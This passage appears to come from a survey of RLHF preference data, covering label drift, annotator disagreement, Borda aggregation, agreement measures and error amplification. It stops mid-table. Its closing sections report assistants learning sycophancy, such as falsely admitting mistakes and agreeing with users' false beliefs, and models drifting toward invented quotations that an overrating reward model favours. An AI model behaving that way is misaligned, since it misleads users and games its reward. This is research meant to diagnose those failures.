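Labels can drift for several reasons. Annotators get tired during a session, and new ones learn the job. Developers rewrite the instructions, as Bai and colleagues did for the evaluators in the Constitutional AI experiments. The workforce changes, as it did during Anthropic's earlier project. Public expectations can change, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that one person's moral preferences may also shift, which a dataset collected at a single time can't show.

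The distribution of labels can also change when nobody's judgement has. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*, describe a change in data as a difference between two joint distributions of inputs and labels. For preference data, the joint distribution has two parts:

P(pair, label) = P(pair) · P(label given the pair)

Label drift is a change in how people judge a given pair of responses. When a policy starts to give different responses, the pairs being compared change, and the labels change with them even if people would judge every old pair as before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists these as separate problems, with calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotator drift, and new data collection and adversarial prompts for unusual responses from the policy.

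Repeating old pairs helps to separate the possible causes, because each one would leave a different pattern.

| Source of change | Expected pattern on old pairs | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue within a session | The same person's labels change late in a session and recover after a break | Shorten sessions; discount late labels |
| Learning | New annotators' labels change, then settle | Discount or relabel their early work |
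| Changed instructions | Most annotators' labels change on the same date | Relabel affected pairs under the new instructions |
| Changed workforce | Each person's labels stay the same, but the average moves | Decide whom the labels should represent, and reweight |
| Changed public expectations | New and experienced annotators' labels move the same way over months | Give newer labels more weight |
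| Changed responses (not label drift) | No change | Keep the old labels and add labels on the new responses |

Several causes can operate at once, and learning may look like a change in expectations if most of the annotators started together.

### When two batches cancel out

Suppose a developer collects two batches of 1,000 labels. Annotators prefer the longer of two otherwise similar responses 60% of the time in batch one and 40% of the time in batch two. A reward model trained only on batch one would score the longer response 0.41 higher, and one trained only on batch two would score it 0.41 lower. In the combined data, annotators prefer the longer response exactly half the time. A reward model trained on that data without collection dates learns to score the two responses equally, even though annotators had a clear preference in each batch.

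The difference between the two batches would be hard to see in the training loss. A model that gives length no weight has an average loss of 0.693 on these labels, while separate models for the two batches would reach 0.673. A developer who saw only the combined loss would probably conclude that people disagree about length.

If annotators have turned against long answers, batch one is out of date, and the developer should give it less weight. But the policy may instead have started writing longer answers, so that batch two compares long answers with very long ones. In that case, the same annotators could have applied the same standard to both batches, and giving batch one less weight would weaken the evidence that very short answers are bad.

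To find out which has happened, the developer can ask annotators to label some of batch one's pairs again while they work on batch two. If about 60% still choose the longer response, the responses have changed. If about 40% now do, the judgements have changed.

The second result would still not show whether anyone changed their mind. Suppose one group of annotators prefers the longer response 70% of the time and another prefers it 20% of the time. If the first group gives 80% of the labels in batch one and 40% in batch two, the overall preference for longer responses falls from 60% to 40%, even though neither group's preferences changed. The developer can discover this only if the dataset records who gave each label.

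### Detecting drift with anchor items

Anchor items are fixed pairs of responses that annotators label again at intervals, mixed in with ordinary work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, preferably in different sessions and with at least 20 other items between them, so that people can't easily remember their earlier answers. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items. Repeating 5% adds 500 labels, which would cost $250 at 50 cents each, or about $2,800 at the estimated price of a Llama 2 comparison. Reversing the order of the responses in some repeats also tests whether people favour a position on the screen.

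The developer needs to know how many anchor labels changed and in which direction. Suppose annotators label 200 anchor pairs twice and change their choice on 64 of them, so agreement is 68%. If they switched from the longer response to the shorter one 32 times and in the opposite direction 32 times, the labels are inconsistent but show no sign of drift. If the counts are 52 and 12, agreement is still 68%, but the share preferring the longer response has fallen by 20 percentage points. If there were no drift and the 64 changes were independent, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about eight, so a difference of 40 would be very unlikely.

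A small set of repeated examples can miss a change in how an annotator uses a rare label. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators judged whether examples were annoying. On 80 hidden repeats each, the first annotator gave the same label 61 times and the second 67 times. But the second annotator called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the next, labelled on another day. The rate was flat within each batch and the examples appeared in random order, so fatigue or an uneven mix of examples is unlikely to explain the jump. On the hidden repeats, this annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, too few changes to distinguish from chance.

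The larger batches showed a possible shift, but there were too few repeats to confirm it. Comparing label rates by batch and annotator requires no extra labeling, but it works only if each batch contains a similar mix of items. The mix usually changes when preference data comes from successive policies, so developers still need anchor items.

People may recognise a memorable anchor pair, which makes their judgements look steadier than they are. The developer also has to update the anchor set for new kinds of response, while keeping some old pairs so that results remain comparable.

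### Giving newer labels more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation to data that contain drift. They begin with a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the reward, r(x, y, t), can change with the time t. The policy should match preferences at the current time T, so their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the usual loss for each label by a weight that depends on its age:

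loss = γ^(T − t − 1) · (ordinary DPO loss)

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95, which the researchers used in several experiments, the weight halves every 13 or 14 time steps. A hundred steps of data then have about the same total weight as 20 steps at full weight.

In the two-batch example, giving batch one half the weight of batch two produces a weighted preference for longer answers of 46.7% and a score gap of −0.13. The correct gap for current preferences is −0.41. Cutting batch one's weight to a tenth of batch two's gives −0.33. The developer has to discount the old labels heavily to get close to the current preference, which also throws away whatever else the model could have learned from them.

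The researchers derive a value of γ for policies of a simple mathematical form:

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

Here B is a limit on how far the correct parameters can move in total, d is the number of features and T is the number of time steps. More drift calls for a smaller γ, so old labels lose weight faster. The upper bound on the method's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) as the number of labels n grows, compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods when preferences don't change. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels, rather than four times as many. The calculation requires B, which a developer would usually have to guess.

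Son and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They created the drift themselves and measured how often each policy ranked pairs according to the newest preferences.

| Source of prompts | Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Opinions move gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% accuracy, against about 55% for ordinary DPO |
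| UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset | One reward model's labels suddenly replace another's | Above 50% even when every changed label reversed; ordinary DPO often learned the old preferences |
| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | Labels move gradually from a helpfulness score to a safety score | More than 10 points better than ordinary DPO |

Non-stationary DPO's advantage reached 20 points when most preferences had reversed and the change was recent. The methods performed about equally when 70% or fewer of the UltraFeedback labels differed between the two reward models, and non-stationary DPO also matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift. Adding the time step to the prompt, which could in principle let the model learn the change, made little difference.

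These results show that the weighting works when the newest labels are right, which was true by design in every test. In the runs with a sudden change on Anthropic's prompts, the researchers also used the known date of the change to choose γ. Real drift would be harder to handle. If batch two came from tired annotators, time weighting would train the policy to follow their mistakes, and if the workforce had changed, it would favour the preferences of whoever joined last. Developers therefore need to know what caused the drift before they apply the weighting. Choosing the exact value of γ may be less of a problem, since final accuracy in a simpler experiment was similar for values between 0.5 and 0.9.

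Another correction is to compare only judgements made close together in time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) took scores that people gave continuously while watching an agent and turned them into preferences by comparing clips only within windows of ten consecutive clips, or about five seconds. Each window gives 45 pairs, and differences below 5% of the scoring range count as no preference. The short window removes the effect of slow changes in how generously a person scores. Preference labels for language models already have much of this protection, because the annotator judges both responses at once. This protection doesn't help if the annotator begins to prefer a different kind of response.

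### Evidence of drift in real labels

There is very little direct evidence of drift in real RLHF data. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used datasets lack the repeated items or time information needed to measure instability. The repeated scores in PRISM and the three-day test of preference labels show that people sometimes change their answers, but neither shows a sustained change in one direction. Bai and colleagues' warning about their changing workforce suggests that drift was likely in Anthropic's early data, but does not measure it.

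Image labelling provides indirect evidence of drift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 small pictures of things such as cats and trucks. They found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. If everyone had been steadily 95% accurate, chance would have produced only one or two such falls. Half of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks, so those checks don't reliably catch such declines.

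But only 0.7% of the annotators had such a large decline, and the task was short. One of them was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures before getting much worse, while another had a brief lapse and recovered. Each picture also has a correct label, which makes a decline easy to see. A tired annotator choosing between two essays might start to favour the shorter or more familiar one, and there would be no answer key to reveal the change.

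*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a possible sign of fatigue in three annotators who labelled seven batches of text. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the first batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two. For two of them, long runs became common in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply, so they may have been labelling without much attention. Runs would also grow longer if later batches contained more texts with the same sentiment, so run length should be checked against the mix of items.

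Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest a less obvious source of drift. Their hypothesis is that sustained stress changes what annotators reward, and that people working under the same conditions may change in the same direction. If s stands for an annotator's state, the reward model learns the average over all the states in the data:

observed preference = average over s of σ(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s))

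Suppose annotators prefer a measured reply to an effusive one 60% of the time normally and 40% of the time under strain. If 30% of the labels come from people under strain, the observed preference is 54%. Collecting more labels in the same conditions would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 60%. If strain pushed people in either direction equally often, its effects would mostly cancel out.

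This hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose predictions and an audit plan, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking. Workers may carry the strain from one task to the other, but public datasets rarely record workloads, breaks or what workers saw earlier. The proposed audit looks for signs of strain in public models' responses, but an emotional style could also come from the instructions or from what users ordinarily like. Anchor items would allow a more direct test. People who already do both kinds of work could label the same pairs after a safety shift and after an ordinary one, in random order, so nobody would have to see more distressing material for the study.

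## Whether a single reward score hides annotator disagreement

Even if every annotator has a settled preference and nobody's labels drift, the reward model still reduces their choices to one score per response. This can erase their disagreement, and reinforcement learning can then amplify whatever preference remains.

### Two populations with the same score

Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer response A and 40% always prefer response B. This is a divided population. In an undecided population, by contrast, every annotator picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If each person labels the pair once, 60% of the labels favour A in both populations, so a perfectly fitted reward model gives A the same advantage:

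gap = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The ideal policy then gives A about 98% of the time. Nobody in the undecided population loses much, but in the divided population 40% of people almost never get the response they prefer.

Agreement between annotators doesn't distinguish the two populations either, because two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time in both (0.6² + 0.4²). Repeating the same comparison with the same annotators would distinguish them.

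*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy almost never gives the response the minority prefers. The paper shows that this can happen even with a perfect reward model, because the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model instead of towards the annotators' split. If annotators prefer response A to response B by 60–40, the policy at β = 1 reproduces that split only if the starting model gave both responses equally often. If the starting model gave A nine times as often as B, the policy would give A 93% of the time.

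To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that training maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x). The best policy then gives each response with probability proportional to e^r, which reproduces the 60–40 split regardless of the starting model. In experiments, a version adapted to natural language reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model.

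A policy that reproduces the split can satisfy fewer users than one that nearly always gives the majority's choice, though. If users are split the same way, a policy that gives A 60% of the time gives users their preferred response 52% of the time. For a policy that gives A 98% of the time, the figure is almost 60%. To serve both groups well, a policy has to identify the user's group, ask the user, or find a response that both groups like.

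### Borda count

With three or more responses, disagreement can also change which one comes out on top. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator was, the date, or which goal the instructions emphasised. They prove that Bradley-Terry learning combines preferences across hidden contexts by Borda count, an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

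BC(y) = average over the other responses z of P(y preferred to z)

The theorem is that the reward model scores y above z exactly when BC(y) is greater than BC(z). It assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the loss is at its minimum, no small change to y's score can improve the fit, so the average win rate the model predicts for y must equal y's actual average win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores and the Borda counts must put the responses in the same order.

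*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. The last column below gives the Bradley-Terry scores that fit these preferences best, with green set to zero.

| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
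| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 | 1.24 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | 0 |

Three out of five people prefer blue to red, but the reward model predicts that 58% prefer red. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the ideal policy would give red about 21 times as often as blue.

If annotators had compared only red and blue, blue would have won, so including green changes the result even though green is nobody's first choice. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda count using the mix of responses that developers sample for comparison. By that definition, red outranks blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sample. The responses that the starting model tends to produce can therefore determine which group of annotators gets the result it prefers. Halpern and colleagues also warn that if a language model produces many paraphrases of one answer, these near-duplicates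 can change the scores of other responses.

Red is defensible because nobody ranks it last, whereas two people rank blue last. Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, which may suit an assistant that has to give everyone the same answer. Critics of the rule say it rewards blandness.

Developers can unintentionally change the rule by taking a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Blue wins both of its contests and comes first. But the majority vote gives a 3–2 result the same label as a 5–0 result, so the labels don't record the minority's preferences.

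*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. This is compatible with the Borda result, because with one label per pair the only "majority" in the data is that person's choice. Borda count and majority preference also can't conflict when people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the top-scoring response then wins every head-to-head contest. The Borda result is also an idealisation. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that reward models restricted to linear functions of fixed features can't implement Borda count, and real reward models have restrictions of their own.

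Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned about strength of preference. In their version of the problem Casper and colleagues described, an assistant for college applicants learns to leave out information about a grant for low-income students, because most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover a response's average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. But the ranking learned from comparisons matches average benefit if disagreement is spread the same way across all responses, which is roughly what developers assume when they treat disagreement as noise.

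Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the three people who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, the totals would be six for blue, five for green and four for red. In a preference dataset, their false labels would look like ordinary disagreement.

### How reward models score contested pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on every label should at least give a smaller score gap to pairs annotators disagree on than to pairs they all agree on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using individual labels they obtained for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside pairs where all the preferences were slight, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

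Three of the researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

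Disagreements about how to refuse a request were also common in MultiPref. Most of these causes are differences in what people want, so more careful labelling wouldn't remove them. The percentages are less certain than they look, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text. For example, a disagreement attributed to response length could have come from a misclick.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B reward models, once on majority labels and once on every individual label. The next table shows the average probability that the MultiPref models gave to an annotator choosing the higher-scoring response.

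| Test pairs | Majority labels | Every label |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Annotators disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Annotators disagreed strongly | 82.0% | 69.0% |

Training on every label lowered the model's confidence on all pairs, rather than on contested pairs in particular. On HelpSteer2, the same change left confidence slightly higher for agreed pairs (71.8%) than for contested ones (67.8%), as it should be. One likely reason the model doesn't separate the two better is that it is trained on each pair once or a few times and has to predict from the text which pairs people will dispute. A long, well-formatted answer may look like a clear winner even when a third of people would find it tiresome.

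So real reward models hide more disagreement than the 60–40 calculation implies. The calculation assumes that the model has learned the split correctly, but here the model gave contested and agreed pairs similar score gaps. AI labels may not reveal this disagreement either. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the MultiPref pairs, it picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

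### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 96% of labels will favour A. If they are 1.4, it predicts 60%. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

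The summary measure r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, and the rest comes from hidden context. The researchers tested it on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The model had detected the conflict between the two goals without information about which goal applied to which label.

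They also tested prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. Both distributional versions initially did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores reduced the rate to 13.4% for the version with evenly spaced scores, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness than the ordinary model. The gain therefore came from caution about disputed responses. A developer might want that caution for dangerous requests, but on a political question the same rule would penalise any answer that a few people strongly dislike.

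A distributional model can't distinguish the divided population from the undecided one, because it learns from the same labels. It can only indicate that something outside the text affected people's choices, and someone then has to find out what that was.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well reward models detect contested pairs, scoring each model by the chance that it rates a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair. Guessing gets 50%. Their ordinary reward models scored between 44% and 49%. A model trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' method scored 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, but predicted people's preferences poorly. Zhang and colleagues' own distributional models, which also learned from ties and preference strength, scored 62% and 65% while predicting preferences about as well as ordinary models. These models are a real improvement, but they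 are still far too unreliable to replace collecting several labels on each pair.

### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Some disagreement may exist only because annotators have to choose between responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts, and on 85 of them (79%) a majority accepted more than one response. They give the date of the country's independence as an example of a question with two good answers, since the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

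These are real human judgements, but the 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence that they considered their choices. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

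Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they assume that training keeps only the most popular response. A reward model could give two acceptable responses nearly equal scores. Whether the policy keeps producing both then depends mostly on β. A score gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by 1.6 at β = 0.1 and by 12 at β = 0.02. Asking annotators whether each response is acceptable, as well as which they prefer, would show developers when the policy should keep producing both.

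### When a majority label is defensible

Researchers are divided over whether training should preserve annotator disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that averaging preferences into one reward model erases conflicting ones, and that comparisons don't show whether an annotator was expressing a personal taste or a view about the public good. But it accepts that a single model can only be so pluralistic, and some disagreement isn't worth preserving. Ghafouri and colleagues argued that some labels record no preference. Developers may also want a consistent rule, such as refusing whenever any user would consider a request unsafe, even if most annotators would rather have an answer.

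The case for a majority label depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three such roles. Evidence about facts needs to be treated separately from evidence about a community's views.

| Role of the annotators | Example | Is a majority label defensible? | Is high agreement a good sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Usually, and the designers can overrule it | Yes |
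| Giving evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Yes, if annotators are competent | Yes |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | No, because the percentage is the finding | Not necessarily |
| Holding authority as a representative sample | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Sometimes, if the process is fair | Not necessarily |

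The argument for majority voting on factual questions depends on annotators being right more often than not. If five annotators each have an independent 40% chance of being right, their majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting produces less accurate labels than a single annotator would. This might happen with the earlier question about two medicines.

Coyne notes that when annotators hold authority, majority rule is easier to justify if people vote on many questions and have other chances to be on the winning side. Suppose every prompt splits annotators 60–40 and the majority's response wins. If the minority is a different mix of people each time, everyone gets the response they prefer on about 60% of prompts. If the same 40% lose every time, they never get the response they prefer, and everyone else always does. A dataset that doesn't record who gave each label looks the same in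 both cases.

InstructGPT's developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, so majority labels were consistent with their aim. A company that claimed its annotators spoke for the public would have trouble defending the same labels. Coyne recommends collecting and combining labels separately for different qualities. Experts could then vote on whether a dose is correct, while a representative sample could show what percentage of people find a response offensive.

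### Measuring the disagreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the chance that two annotators give a pair the same label. If a share p of annotators prefers A, it is p² + (1 − p)². Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

With responses shown in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so raw agreement of 68% gives a kappa of 0.36. If annotators instead mark responses as safe or unsafe, and call 90% of them safe, chance agreement is 82%, so even 88% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33.

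Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and when the labels are on a scale, it can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the 68% example, alpha is also 0.36. Zhang and colleagues used a version of kappa that also weights large disagreements more heavily, and found values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

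None of these numbers measures the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. If a share p of annotators prefers response A in a pair, the best possible guess about the next label is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The accuracy ceiling is the average of this over all pairs, E[max(p, 1 − p)], and it can differ between two datasets with the same agreement.

| | Every pair splits 80–20 | 64% of pairs split evenly, the rest are unanimous |
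|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 68% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy ceiling | 80% | 68% |
| Pairs on which ten annotators would all agree | 11% | 36% |

These are the two extremes, so if annotators agree at rate a, the ceiling lies between a and ½ + √((a − ½)/2). InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling between about 73% and 84%. The reward models' accuracy of 72.4% could have been almost at the ceiling or more than ten points below it.

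Labelling some pairs many times would narrow this range. Ten labels on each of 200 pairs would cost about $11,000 at the Llama 2 estimate, and counting the unanimous pairs would show which extreme was closer. The labels still wouldn't show whether an 80–20 split came from a minority view or from mistakes.

Ceilings also matter when researchers test models on disputed items. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained classifiers on social media posts that three annotators had each marked as hateful, offensive or normal. An ordinary classifier matched the majority label on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of disputed ones. Some of this drop, which the researchers attribute to majority voting, was unavoidable. If the wider population splits 60–40 on a post, the majority of three annotators matches the wider majority only 65% of the time, so even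 a model that always predicted the population's majority label would often be marked wrong.

In the divided population, a model that gives a response the same score for every annotator can predict at most 60% of labels, while a model given each annotator's identity could predict all of them. In the undecided population, annotators' identities don't improve the predictions. A developer can therefore estimate how much stable disagreement a single score hides by training one reward model with annotators' identities and one without, then comparing their accuracy on new labels from the same people.

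*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 60 simulated annotators, split equally into groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of choices, while separate models for groups found by clustering predicted 67.9%. Because the researchers built the conflict into the data, the result shows that the comparison can detect such groups, but not how common they are among real annotators.

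Muhumuza and colleagues came closer to a test with people by giving each of 106 annotators a separate output in one classifier. But they averaged those outputs before measuring accuracy, which reduced the disagreement to a single prediction again. Accuracy on disputed posts fell to 54.5%, although the classifier was less confident when it confused hateful and offensive posts. Comparing each output with new labels from the same annotator would have shown how much of the disagreement was predictable.

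## Whether training amplifies errors already in the labels

If nearly all annotators make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a clear preference, because few labels contradict it. Collecting more labels from the same people under the same conditions would only repeat the mistake.

### Errors that annotators share

Suppose a user says that the bug in a program is on line 12, when it is on line 30. One response rewrites line 12 and gives a long, confident explanation. The other says that line 12 is fine and points to line 30. Annotators who don't have time to run the program choose the first response 70% of the time, so a reward model fitted to their labels scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher than the correct one.

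The labels don't show whether a response won because it was longer, more confident or more agreeable. If these traits usually occur together in the dataset, the reward model may treat all three as signs of quality.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that correlation between annotators' errors also makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If any two annotators' errors have a correlation of ρ, n labels carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 labels are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Quality control based on agreement wouldn't catch these errors, and could remove the one annotator who ran the program.

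### How a rare mistake can take over

Suppose 2% of the starting model's responses contain an invented quotation, and the reward model overrates each by 1.0. About 4% of random pairs (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) contain exactly one such response. In all other pairs, the mistake affects both responses equally or neither, so it doesn't change the prediction. If the reward model's accuracy is 72% on those pairs and 50% on the affected ones, its overall accuracy falls only to 71.1%. On a test set of 1,000 comparisons, the size Meta used for each batch, the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the drop would be too small to detect.

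That assumes the test labels are right. If the people who labelled the test pairs were also misled by the quotations, learning the mistake would raise the reward model's measured accuracy.

The effect on the policy is much larger. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of an invented quotation by e^(1.0/0.1), or about 22,000. The odds rise from 2:98 to about 450:1, so the share of responses containing one rises from 2% to 99.8%, other things being equal.

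| β | Odds multiplied by | Responses with an invented quotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.8% |

Responses with invented quotations often differ from the others in ways that also affect their reward. If they were worse in ways that the reward model scored correctly, by 0.6 on average, their net advantage would be 0.4, and at β = 0.1 about 53% of the ideal policy's responses would contain an invented quotation. Real training also stops short of the ideal policy. But the starting model was already inventing quotations, so the mistake doesn't depend on the reward model being unreliable on unfamiliar responses.

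### Why low average error is not enough

The same calculation shows why a reward model can have a very low average error and still produce a bad policy. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that the reward model overrates, and c the amount by which it overrates them. Its average error is p·c. The overrated responses make up more than half of the ideal policy's output when

c > β · ln[(1 − p)/p]

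At β = 0.1, if 2% of responses are overrated (p = 2%), an overrating of 0.39 is enough to ruin the policy, and the average error is only 0.008. If one response in 10,000 is overrated, the overrating has to be 0.92, but the average error is less than 0.0001. The average error needed to ruin the policy shrinks as overrated responses become rarer, so no single level of average error is safe for every starting model. The KL penalty doesn't change this conclusion, since β only affects how large the overrating has to be.

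This is a worst-case result. It averages the error over the starting model's responses, and it assumes that the mistakes fall where they do the most harm and that training finds the ideal policy. Errors scattered evenly over good and bad responses would do much less damage.

A limit on the reward model's largest error does limit how far the selected policy can fall short of the best one. If every score is within δ of the correct one, the estimated average reward of any policy is off by at most δ. The selected policy can then fall at most 2δ short of the best possible value of the training objective, because its estimated reward may be δ too high and the best policy's may be δ too low. In principle, a low enough average error also limits the largest one. But a language model can give an enormous number of responses, each with a tiny probability, so the average would have to be far lower than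 any test set could confirm.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that rare responses can determine which way training moves the policy. Suppose that half of the starting model's responses agree with a user's false belief and half correct it. All the corrections score 1.0. Of the agreeing responses, 99% score 0 and 1% score 2.0, so they score far lower on average. At β = 1, training reduces agreement from 50% to 28%. At β = 0.1, with the same reward model, the few high-scoring responses dominate and agreement rises to 99.5%.

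### Agreement with the user in preference labels

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-studied example of an error that models might learn from labels. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

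"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether preference labels could be responsible for sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model predicted the annotators' choices from those features 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although annotators also favoured truthful responses.

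No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. But a 56–44 preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, and at β = 0.1 the ideal policy would multiply the odds of such a feature by 11. If nothing else counteracted it, a feature that began in 20% of responses would end up in about 74%.

Other pressures in training often counteract an error in the labels. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this is because agreement is only one of several features that raise a response's score.

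One weakness of the analysis is that it doesn't separate deserved from undeserved agreement. A response that agrees with a correct statement should usually win. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two by having a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each response supported it. Its judgements about inappropriate agreement matched people's on about 92% of nearly 400 test items. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes from members of the public on answers to their own questions) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries).

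| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
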